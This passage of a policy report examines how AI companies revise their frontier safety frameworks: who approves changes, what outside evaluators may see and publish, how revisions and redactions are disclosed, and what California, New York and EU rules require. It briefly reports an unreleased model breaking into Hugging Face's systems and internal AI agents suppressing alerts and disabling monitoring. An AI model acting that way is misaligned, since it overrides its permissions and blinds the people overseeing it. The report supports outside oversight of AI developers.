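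Anthropic listed its shares in November. Its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them choose the three directors the Trust doesn't appoint.

### OpenAI

Fewer people have to agree to a revision at OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) described its Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional body that evaluates risk levels, thresholds and safeguards. As with decisions about models, the group reviews proposed amendments to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides. The person who decides whether a model is safe enough to release can therefore also change the rules for that decision without a prior board vote.

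The main check on this is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and OpenAI gave it and the full board authority to delay a launch. OpenAI went further in an October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general. Stokel-Walker reports that the agreement lets the committee require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds.

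On paper, OpenAI's committee has more power over a particular decision than the Trust has at Anthropic. The committee could presumably make OpenAI restore a rule that the company had loosened. But it would have to step in to do so, whereas a change at Anthropic needs the board's approval before it takes effect.

The committee's independence is also limited. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the company must consider only its mission when it makes safety decisions. But people have to apply that rule, and many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, is a non-voting observer there. But the Foundation owns 26% of the company, so even a director with no personal stake oversees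 an institution whose wealth grows with OpenAI's value.

OpenAI's history also shows that a formal power can be hard to use. In November 2023, its board fired Altman. He returned four days later under pressure from employees and investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the board fired him over a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, so the episode did not test safety oversight. Still, a committee considering whether to overrule the chief executive would probably remember it.

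### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

It is less clear who at OpenAI would draft a revision. The obvious candidate is the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, reportedly viewing the move as streamlining before a stock market listing. Constantin repeated the report on August 17 and added OpenAI's denial the next day. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and explained that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin's outlet conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

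In both accounts, senior staff are responsible for separate areas of risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether the result is still a team.

For revisions, it matters more whether someone compares the areas with each other. If one leader drafts the cybersecurity threshold and another drafts the biology threshold, each could be sensible on its own, but the two could require very different standards of proof. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could catch this. But on the day it issued the denial, OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite the framework, and it doesn't appear to have said who is writing the new version.

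### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind discloses the least about its procedure. Under version 2.0 of its framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and/or Google's Trust and Compliance Council would approve the company's plan for responding when a model set off an alert. The "and/or" left unclear which council had the final say. This arrangement also didn't cover amendments to the framework.

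The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called version 3.1's new governance section thin. It said the section mentions responsibilities and escalation procedures but doesn't say who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Google DeepMind may involve outsiders "as needed". When it removed its second misalignment level in April, nobody outside the company could tell which body had agreed to this or whether anyone had objected.

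### How guideline panels handle conflicts of interest

Most of the people who decide on these amendments work for the company or sit on its board. Medical guideline groups would consider many of them to have a conflict of interest.

The Guidelines International Network, an association of groups that develop guidelines, published principles on conflicts of interest in 2015. Under these principles, panel members should publicly declare their interests on a standard form and update the declaration at each meeting. The chair should have no direct financial conflict. An expert with a conflict can join the discussion if the panel needs their knowledge, but nobody with a direct financial conflict should help decide the direction or strength of a recommendation. A separate committee should oversee these rules so that panels don't have to police their own members.

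WHO also separates the team that reviews the evidence from the panel that votes. Another body, the Guidelines Review Committee, must approve the finished guideline before WHO publishes it, and mainly checks that the panel followed WHO's methods. On paper, OpenAI similarly gives its evaluators, advisory group and chief executive different roles, but they all work for OpenAI.

*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations* (Nejstgaard et al., 2020) pooled earlier studies to see whether conflicts change what experts recommend. Guidelines with financial conflicts of interest were 1.26 times as likely to favor the product as guidelines without them. That figure came from only 86 guidelines, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.69, so there may be no effect. When the researchers also included advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews, the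 ratio was again 1.26, with an interval of 1.09 to 1.44. At that ratio, if half of the documents without conflicts favored a drug, about 63% of those with conflicts would.

The studies were observational, and drug companies may simply hire experts who already like their products. But a bias of this size would be very hard to detect in any single decision. Nobody could run the same comparison in AI, because no group of frameworks has approvers without a stake in the outcome.

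If Anthropic followed the Network's principles, its chief executive could explain a proposed amendment to the board but not vote on it. A stricter voting rule might be easier to adopt, such as the 80% majority that WHO's remdesivir panel required for a strong recommendation. On a board of seven, that means six votes. The three directors whom the Trust doesn't appoint would then need support from three of its appointees, rather than the one they would need under a simple majority. But a few directors could also block a new protection, unless the rule covered only amendments that loosen the policy.

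### What outside reviewers can see and publish

Outside reviewers could provide some of the missing independence. The terms Anthropic gave them improved quickly in the autumn of 2026. On September 1, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR did the work unpaid and had access to the model for ten business days. It relied mainly on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

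Anthropic had even more control over an October review of its risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three METR researchers saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. It neither used the veto nor redacted anything, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. An unused veto can still influence a review, because a reviewer who hopes to work with the company again may soften a criticism in the first draft, though there is no evidence that METR did so.

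That review began under older terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. For its November reviews, METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the redactions affected the findings.

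Funding remains a problem. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but it is paying the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

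OpenAI has been more restrictive. In September, Altman also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company published principles for assessors later that month, which included giving OpenAI time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as the four assessors. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will publish some of them.

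Two of the assessors have described their terms in detail, Apollo in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
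| Limits on publication | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor can disclose | How redactions affected its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm a statement | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how its restrictions affected the conclusions |

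The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation. The model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased, so under these terms Transluce could not have published any findings about it. Transluce will still give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee. It first raises disagreements about access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI, and can then appeal to executives and the committee. It can also take concerns directly to the committee. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest, whereas in medicine the panel's own side does the screening.

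Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees not on a pre-approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

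In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the program and the choice of assessors but argued that it fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The missing messages matter a great deal to anyone judging a revision. Test results can show whether a model met a threshold, but a company's reasons for moving the threshold are more likely to be in its internal discussions.

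### Whether any outsider approves a change

No outside reviewer appears to have the power to approve or reject changes to any of the three frameworks. Reviewers such as METR judge whether a company's account of its risks is sound, and they mostly take the thresholds as given. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research only a week before the cutoff date for METR's November review. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on recent changes to the policy, but METR's published reviews cover the sections on misalignment and automated research.

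Some companies come closer to requiring outside approval. Anthropic's board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures, but both bodies are part of their company's governance structure. Magic's board takes advice from outside experts before it raises a threshold, but it can presumably reject that advice.

Anthropic hopes that embedded evaluators will verify that it is keeping its safety commitments. This is useful, but if the company loosens a commitment, an evaluator can truthfully report that the company is keeping the looser version. Evaluators would have to review the amendment to catch this, and the company might still ignore them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions about development.

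### The case for company control

Companies can reasonably argue that outside approval would be too slow. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect in the 134 days from February 24 to July 8, 2026. METR's staff spent 78 days studying the acceleration of Anthropic's research. If an outsider had spent 78 days on each version in turn, the five approvals would have taken more than a year.

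That comparison exaggerates the problem, since reading an amendment is much easier than measuring the pace of research. A company can also adopt stricter safeguards before it changes its framework, as OpenAI did with Astra. Requiring approval would mainly delay looser rules, and most of those can wait unless the existing rule is causing harm, such as a security procedure that holds up an urgent repair.

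Secrecy is a better objection to outside approval, because the evidence for changing a weapons threshold may include details that would help someone build a weapon, and the evidence on AI research includes trade secrets. Embedded assessors show that a company can share some of this material safely. But a company that chooses what its assessors see could win approval for a bad amendment by showing them only part of the evidence. This could be worse than having no outside approver, because the approval would make the amendment look better justified than it was.

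Company control also makes clear who is responsible. When it announced its work with Accenture, Anthropic wrote that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". If an outsider approved a threshold and a model below it then caused a disaster, the company and the outsider could each blame the other. Few outside organizations could approve revisions, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

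An outside approver could avoid some of these problems by taking a narrower role, modeled on WHO's Guidelines Review Committee. It could check whether a company had explained its amendment, given its evidence and compared the old rule with the new one, while the company remained responsible for the rule itself. Such an approver could have asked for the explanation missing from Anthropic's May 2026 changelog without seeing any confidential information.

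## What is published about a revision

Outsiders cannot block a revision at the three main companies, but they can object to one if they notice it. To do so, they need the old text, the new text, a redline (a copy that marks every word added or removed), a reason for each change, the evidence behind the reason, and the date the new text takes effect.

A weakening is easier to miss if the revision lacks a redline, a reason or an effective date. Without a redline, readers have to find the change themselves. Without a reason, they can see that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons now requires a model to replace a specialist, but not what was wrong with the old threshold. Without an effective date, they can't tell which rules applied when a company released a model. A missing date would have mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing its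 first model under that standard.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old text | Every version, on one page | No single archive found | Earlier versions available |
| New text | Yes | Yes, but the rewrite announced in August 2026 has not appeared | Yes |
| Redline | For five of eight revisions | None found | None found |
| Reasons | Changelog in the policy, and notes on its website | Announcement of the 2025 version | Changelog, and a press release for every version except 3.1 |
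| Evidence | Mostly argument | Mostly argument | None found for particular edits |
| Date | Effective date of each version | Date of each version | Date of each version |

OpenAI has revised its framework only once, so its record is short. All three companies are weakest at publishing the evidence behind their revisions. They publish many test results, but these are about particular models and rarely show why a rule had to change.

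### Anthropic's redlines and changelog

Anthropic publishes the most about its revisions, but it lists versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0 of its policy without redlines showing what changed. Readers need redlines most for those versions, because in them Anthropic widened its exception for competition, dropped the deadline for defining its next set of tests, and withdrew its promise to pause.

A redline would have suited version 2.1 well, since Anthropic described it as a set of minor updates. It might not have helped much with version 3.0, because Anthropic rewrote the whole document and a redline would have marked nearly every line. A table would work better for a rewrite, with one row for each old commitment and a note on whether the company kept, changed, moved or dropped it. For version 3.0, one row would have covered radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic removed from its weapons thresholds.

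The changelog has a similar gap. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the entry for version 2.0 describes eleven changes, while the entry for version 3.0 has only two sentences, which call the update a comprehensive rewrite and link to the announcement for a summary. Anthropic promises to record the differences between versions in the changelog, and a link arguably doesn't do that. The fullest explanation of the rewrite is Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post that he introduced as his own views and not Anthropic's, so the company can't be held to the reasons in it.

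Readers can still learn a lot by comparing the texts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 opens by calling it "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". In May 2026, the top of Anthropic's policy page described the policy as a way of anticipating and securing against emerging threats. By December, Anthropic used the word "voluntary" there too. The policy was always voluntary in that Anthropic chose to adopt it, so the new wording is accurate, but it gives a very different impression of how firmly the company has bound itself.

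Anthropic's website and the changelog inside its policy don't always list the same changes. For version 2.1, the website mentioned the new promise to reconsider all thresholds whenever the company upgraded its safeguards. Only the changelog said that Anthropic was dropping its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. Someone who read just the website would have thought the company had added a commitment, when it had replaced a stricter one. For version 3.1, the changelog lists a change to how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its risk reports, but the website doesn't.

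Headings can also mislead. In the changelog for version 2.0, under a heading about having "clarified" its security threat models, Anthropic removed from its basic security standard a commitment to protect models against distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Anthropic's reason was that models covered by that standard had not reached potentially harmful capabilities. That may be a good reason, but the edit loosened the standard, and a reader skimming the headings would not have guessed that.

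The entry for version 3.4 is much better. It lists five numbered changes and explains most of them, including one that makes the company's reports harder to check. Anthropic used to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular security clearance, but now it only has to share them with at least 200 employees. The entry explains that Anthropic made this change because some of the information is very sensitive and the company is growing.

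Anthropic relies partly on these employees to object if the public version leaves out too much. The minimum of 200 doesn't rise as the company grows, so if 5,000 people had regular clearance, it would cover only 4% of them. Everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. Still, outsiders can discuss this loosening because Anthropic described it plainly and gave its reason.

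### The archive of roadmap goals

Anthropic keeps better records of its safety roadmap, although the goals in it aren't binding. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is an archive of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. Each entry can include the goal's original wording, target date and outcome, and the date Anthropic removed it from the roadmap.

One archived goal concerned jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's misuse filters. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders who find them in its own filters. In February 2026, it set a goal of developing an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined. It expected to need until January 2027 and had only moderate confidence that it would succeed. In October, it announced that it had built an automated system and met the goal early.

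Readers can check the result against the goal's original wording only because the archive preserves it. The goal covered filters for both chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic described a comparison with the bounties it ran against its biological weapons filters between April 20 and September 11. That may be a fair test, since the same method could work on both kinds of filter.

The archive also helps outsiders check whether Anthropic lowers goals simply because it can't meet them, which it has said it will try not to do. The archive can't show whether a goal was ambitious to begin with. In April, Anthropic completed a goal that only required it to launch some security research projects, then replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects.

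### Changes without an announcement

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026 without a press release. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, every earlier version had come with one. The company had little obvious reason to hide the update, since some of the changes were improvements. The update raised the recommended security for models that people could misuse, adding background checks for staff with sensitive access and a 24-hour incident response team.

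But in the same version, Google DeepMind replaced its promise to update the framework every year with a promise to review it. It also allowed itself to reset alerts that go off early, and it removed a misalignment level. The commentary lists six changes but none of these three. It is a short summary and isn't presented as complete, but if a specialist's summary leaves these changes out, most readers would probably need a redline to find them.

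A company can also apply its framework in an important new way without publicizing it. Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Two days later, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The newest entry on its *Announcements* page was about the start of investor presentations for its share sale. Zinner compared three versions of the same paragraph and noticed that Anthropic had also deleted a sentence telling investors that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

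IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reported from the filing of November 2 that Anthropic was considering a revision to the policy to ensure that humans always control the development of its frontier models. Anthropic told investors that it did not intend to let Claude design new frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, even if this became technically possible. When Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, version 3.4 was still the newest version listed, so no such revision had taken effect.

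One advantage of securities filings is that the regulator keeps a dated copy of every amendment and the company can't edit old ones, so Zinner could compare the three paragraphs. But Anthropic wrote the filings for investors, and someone following its safety policy would have had little reason to look there for a threshold decision. Anthropic could have written a dated note on the policy page, with a link to the filing, in a few minutes.

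### What Anthropic redacted

Even when a company announces a decision, readers may not be able to check the evidence for it. In its November assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential details that could help rivals speed up.

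METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either in the table or elsewhere in the text, but warned that some were hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information. So readers know roughly what kind of information is missing, which is much better than not knowing that anything is missing.

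Mowshowitz listed what METR had been able to examine, including data on each stage of training, the computing power used, scores of internal models and forecasts for a future one. He noted that METR had found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The redaction is significant because Anthropic's threshold requires that the current trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Outsiders can see METR's conclusion on that point but not the reasoning behind it. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, so other experts might have read it differently.

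Earlier in the year, companies had withheld less of what METR relied on. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. These projects differ too much to prove a trend, but companies could plausibly withhold more as their models approach a threshold, since the evidence also becomes more valuable to rivals.

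A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring data and a staff survey that readers could see only in summary.

Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has required it to disclose every redaction in the public version of a risk report and to try to give a brief reason for each. The policy lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as possible reasons, but allows others. The requirement doesn't clearly cover evidence Anthropic never included in the report, or sentences it worded differently in private. For example, Brinsa pointed out that Anthropic described its speedup less confidently in private than in the public August report,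 a difference readers could not have learned about from marked redactions alone.

Once a model crosses the threshold for automated research, an external review also becomes compulsory if the report is too heavily redacted for an outside reader to judge its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide whether that is the case, but outside readers cannot.

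### What medical guideline groups report

In 2017, Vernooij and colleagues published CheckUp, a 16-item checklist to help medical guideline groups show readers what they changed in an update and how. Most of the items have some equivalent in a safety framework. The table compares the checklist with version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, one of the best-documented revisions so far, and combines the four items on evidence.

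| What CheckUp asks a group to report | What Anthropic reported for version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| How to tell the new version from the old one | Version number, date and redline |
| Why the group made the update | Reasons for most changes |
| Changes in scope or purpose, with reasons | A new cutoff date for what risk reports cover, with a reason |
| Which sections the group reviewed | Only the changes |
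| Which recommendations are new, changed, unchanged or deleted | No labels in the text, but the redline helps |
| How recommendations changed, and why | Five numbered changes |
| Who took part | The offices that propose and approve changes |
| The participants' interests | Nothing |
| The role of the funder | Nothing |
| How the group found, selected, assessed and combined new evidence | Only that issues had "come up in discussion" |
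| How outsiders reviewed the update | Nothing |
| How the group will put the changes into practice | Nothing specific |
| How the group will make future updates | A procedure, but no date |

Anthropic does well on the items about the text and poorly on the items about people and evidence. Some of the gaps are understandable. A company doesn't need a literature search to fix an ambiguous definition, and readers already know who pays its staff. But Anthropic could have told readers who raised the problem with its threshold, whether any current model was close to that threshold, and whether anyone outside the company had seen a draft.

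Guideline groups also put labels on individual recommendations. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes guidance for England's health service, puts a year beside each one. It adds "new" if it has reviewed the evidence and added or changed the recommendation, and "amended" if it has changed the meaning without a new review. Australia's living stroke guideline has a label for recommendations that stayed the same after the panel considered new evidence.

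The distinction between "new" and "amended" would be particularly useful in safety frameworks. Anthropic's threshold for automated research would be labeled "amended 2026", because the company changed it after discussion and cited no new data. The label would stop readers from assuming that new evidence had prompted the change, without implying that the change was wrong. But labels have to be complete to be useful. WHO's panel dated its remdesivir advice for severe illness back to 2020 without noting that the original advice was the opposite.

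### Independent trackers

Some changes become public only because outsiders notice them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, monitors AI companies' policies for unannounced changes. In March 2025, it noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website the voluntary safety commitments it made to the Biden administration in 2023. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section to prevent confusion. By its own account, the company had changed the page but not the policy, and a tracker can't tell the difference by comparing texts.

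The group has also caught problems that didn't involve an edit. In May 2025, it pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for publishing a finished framework, which came out that August. In February 2026, it accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model with High cybersecurity capability without some of the safeguards its framework required for such models. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

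A redline would not have helped in the OpenAI case, because the text did not change. Either OpenAI's reading was new and weakened the rule as much as an edit would have, or OpenAI had always read the rule this way and the text had been misleading since April 2025. For outsiders to tell which, a company would have to log and date its important interpretations as well as its edits. Courts and tax authorities publish rulings partly for this reason.

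Trackers can compare only what companies publish, and a small nonprofit can't check every page, policy document and securities filing of a dozen companies. Software can now do much of the comparing, but judging which differences matter is harder. Trackers would be more useful if companies published every version at a fixed address, in a format that software can easily read.

### What disclosure costs

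A company could publish most of what readers need with almost no effort. It already has the old text, the new text and the date, and software can mark the differences between the two versions in seconds. Writing a reason for each change takes longer, but the company's board should have asked for one anyway.

Evidence can be dangerous to disclose. Detailed results on biological weapons could show an attacker which steps a model helps with most. A description of a weak safeguard could help someone get around it, so a company may need to fix the weakness before disclosing it. A company can disclose that it raised a threshold or dropped a safeguard without these risks, unless the announcement itself would help attackers find a weakness.

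Anthropic's competitive reason for redacting METR's assessment is harder to weigh. It has some merit even for people who care only about safety. If rapid progress is itself dangerous, publishing the methods that speed up Anthropic's research could increase the danger by speeding up its rivals too. But those methods are also worth a lot of money, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made a particular redaction for safety or for profit.

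The argument is also stronger for methods than for results. Rivals can learn little from METR's figure of 1.97 about how Anthropic achieved its speedup, yet readers learned more from it than from anything in the public risk report. Forecasts are in between, because they can reveal when a company expects to finish its next model. Anthropic might still have been able to publish a rough range for its expected pace without naming the models.

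Delaying publication reduces some of these drawbacks. By METR's faster estimate, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about sevenfold in a year, so a rival would gain little from year-old test scores. A company could agree to release such material after 12 months unless the material could still help someone build a weapon. The release would come too late to influence the original decision, but it would let outsiders check whether the company had described its evidence fairly. The company would know about this later check when it wrote the public version.

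For decisions that can't wait, someone outside the company has to see the evidence in private. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for METR's access. He suggested that Congress should want to see the full assessment and endorsed a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could at least question the company about what they read, though they would need technical help to interpret it. A leak could also cause the harm the redactions were meant to prevent.

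Publishing details of revisions can also harm a company's reputation. Many of the best-documented cases of weakened commitments come from Anthropic, partly because it revises its policy often and partly because it publishes old versions, redlines and a changelog that critics can search. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published less for outsiders to examine. Ranking companies by the number of weakened commitments that outsiders have found would therefore penalize the most open company and give the others a reason to publish less.

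## What the law requires when a framework changes

When disclosure is voluntary, a company that explains its revisions attracts more criticism than one that keeps quiet. A legal duty to explain applies to both companies. California has had one since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has a code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with its AI Act. All three require companies to review their frameworks regularly, which guards against stagnation, and to explain changes, which guards against quiet weakening. None requires a company to get permission before loosening a commitment.

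### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its rules on frameworks apply to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and comply with a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and revisions to the framework itself.

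A company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It must also describe "any criteria that trigger updates", but it chooses the criteria, and the word "any" seems to allow it to have none. Still, a yearly review is more than most companies in METR's comparison had promised.

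Only the state's attorney general can sue for violations, and the penalty for each is at most $1 million, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a materially misleading statement about the framework, and failing to comply with the framework. A company that breaks a promise in its framework therefore breaks the law, even though it chose to make the promise.

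How much the penalty deters a company depends on how courts count violations, which the Act doesn't specify. Suppose a company saves $200 million a year by switching off a filter that its framework requires. The maximum penalty is $1 million if a court treats the whole year as one violation, but $365 million, more than the company saved, if it counts each day separately.

California also has a procedure for updating part of the Act. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether people outside a company can verify that a definition applies. Outsiders would have difficulty verifying whether many of the companies' own thresholds have been met. The recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts on them, and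 the yearly review doesn't have to cover the definition of "catastrophic risk".

### The EU code of practice

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is for providers of models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Following it is optional, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission is due to begin enforcing them on August 2, 2026. Its powers include requesting information, demanding access to models and recalling them.

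A company that signs the code must assess its framework every 12 months after it puts a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it, or will do so. The code gives three examples of such grounds:

- The company will change how it develops models, and this could foreseeably make the risk from one of them unacceptable.
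- A serious incident or near miss, involving its own models or similar ones, suggests that the risk from one of its models is unacceptable.
- The risk from a model has changed or probably will, for example because the model has gained new abilities or a safeguard has become less effective.

OpenAI arguably had several such grounds in 2026. KQED reported that the attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. OpenAI's finding that Astra might be Critical concerned a change in a model's abilities. In October, the company reported that AI agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Because the code also counts incidents with similar models, the Hugging Face breach could have obliged other companies to reassess their frameworks.

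SB 53 doesn't require a developer to review its framework after any of these events. The law's separate duty to report incidents may not have covered the Hugging Face breach either, since it mostly applies when an incident causes death, injury or catastrophic damage.

Under the code, a framework assessment has two parts. The company first judges whether its processes suit the risks from its models, both now and over the next 12 months. It then checks whether it has followed the framework since the last assessment, records any breaches and the reasons for them, and plans how to avoid more.

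The framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model above the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, and an outline of the safeguards that each tier would require. Critics found OpenAI's 2025 framework weak on both forecasting and the safeguards for Critical models. But the code requires only a "high-level description" of the safeguards, so a company could comply and still have most of the details to work out when a model reached the tier.

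After an assessment, the company must update its framework "without undue delay". Every update needs a changelog explaining how and why the text changed, with a version number and a date. The company must give the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, access to the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. The company decides how it confirms an update, so it has some control over when the five days begin. The provisions on updates don't require it to publish the changelog, so the public may not see all the reasons for a change that the AI Office sees.

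### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing on amendments with lawmakers. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". On March 27, 2026, she signed the amendments, which bring the Act into line with California's law. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

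New York's amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats California's rules on revision almost word for word. One difference is that New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. A more detailed framework is easier to breach, and changes to it are easier to notice.

New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to carry out the Act. The office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, including whether companies must send it their frameworks. It could probably use this power to require redlines or archives of old versions without a new law.

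| | California | EU code | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force, but optional | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| What triggers a review | A year passing | 12 months passing, or earlier grounds for concern | A year passing |
| Which changes need a reason | Material ones | All | Material ones |
| Reason required | A justification | A changelog of how and why | A justification |
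| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after the company confirms the update | 30 days |
| Recipient | The public | The AI Office | The public, and possibly the new state office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | None in the code itself | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Illinois has passed a law of the same kind, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

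### Whether federal law displaces the state rules

No federal law appears to have displaced these state rules by early December 2026, although several attempts are under way. Under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies on December 11, 2025 to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order can lead to lawsuits, but it doesn't repeal any state law.

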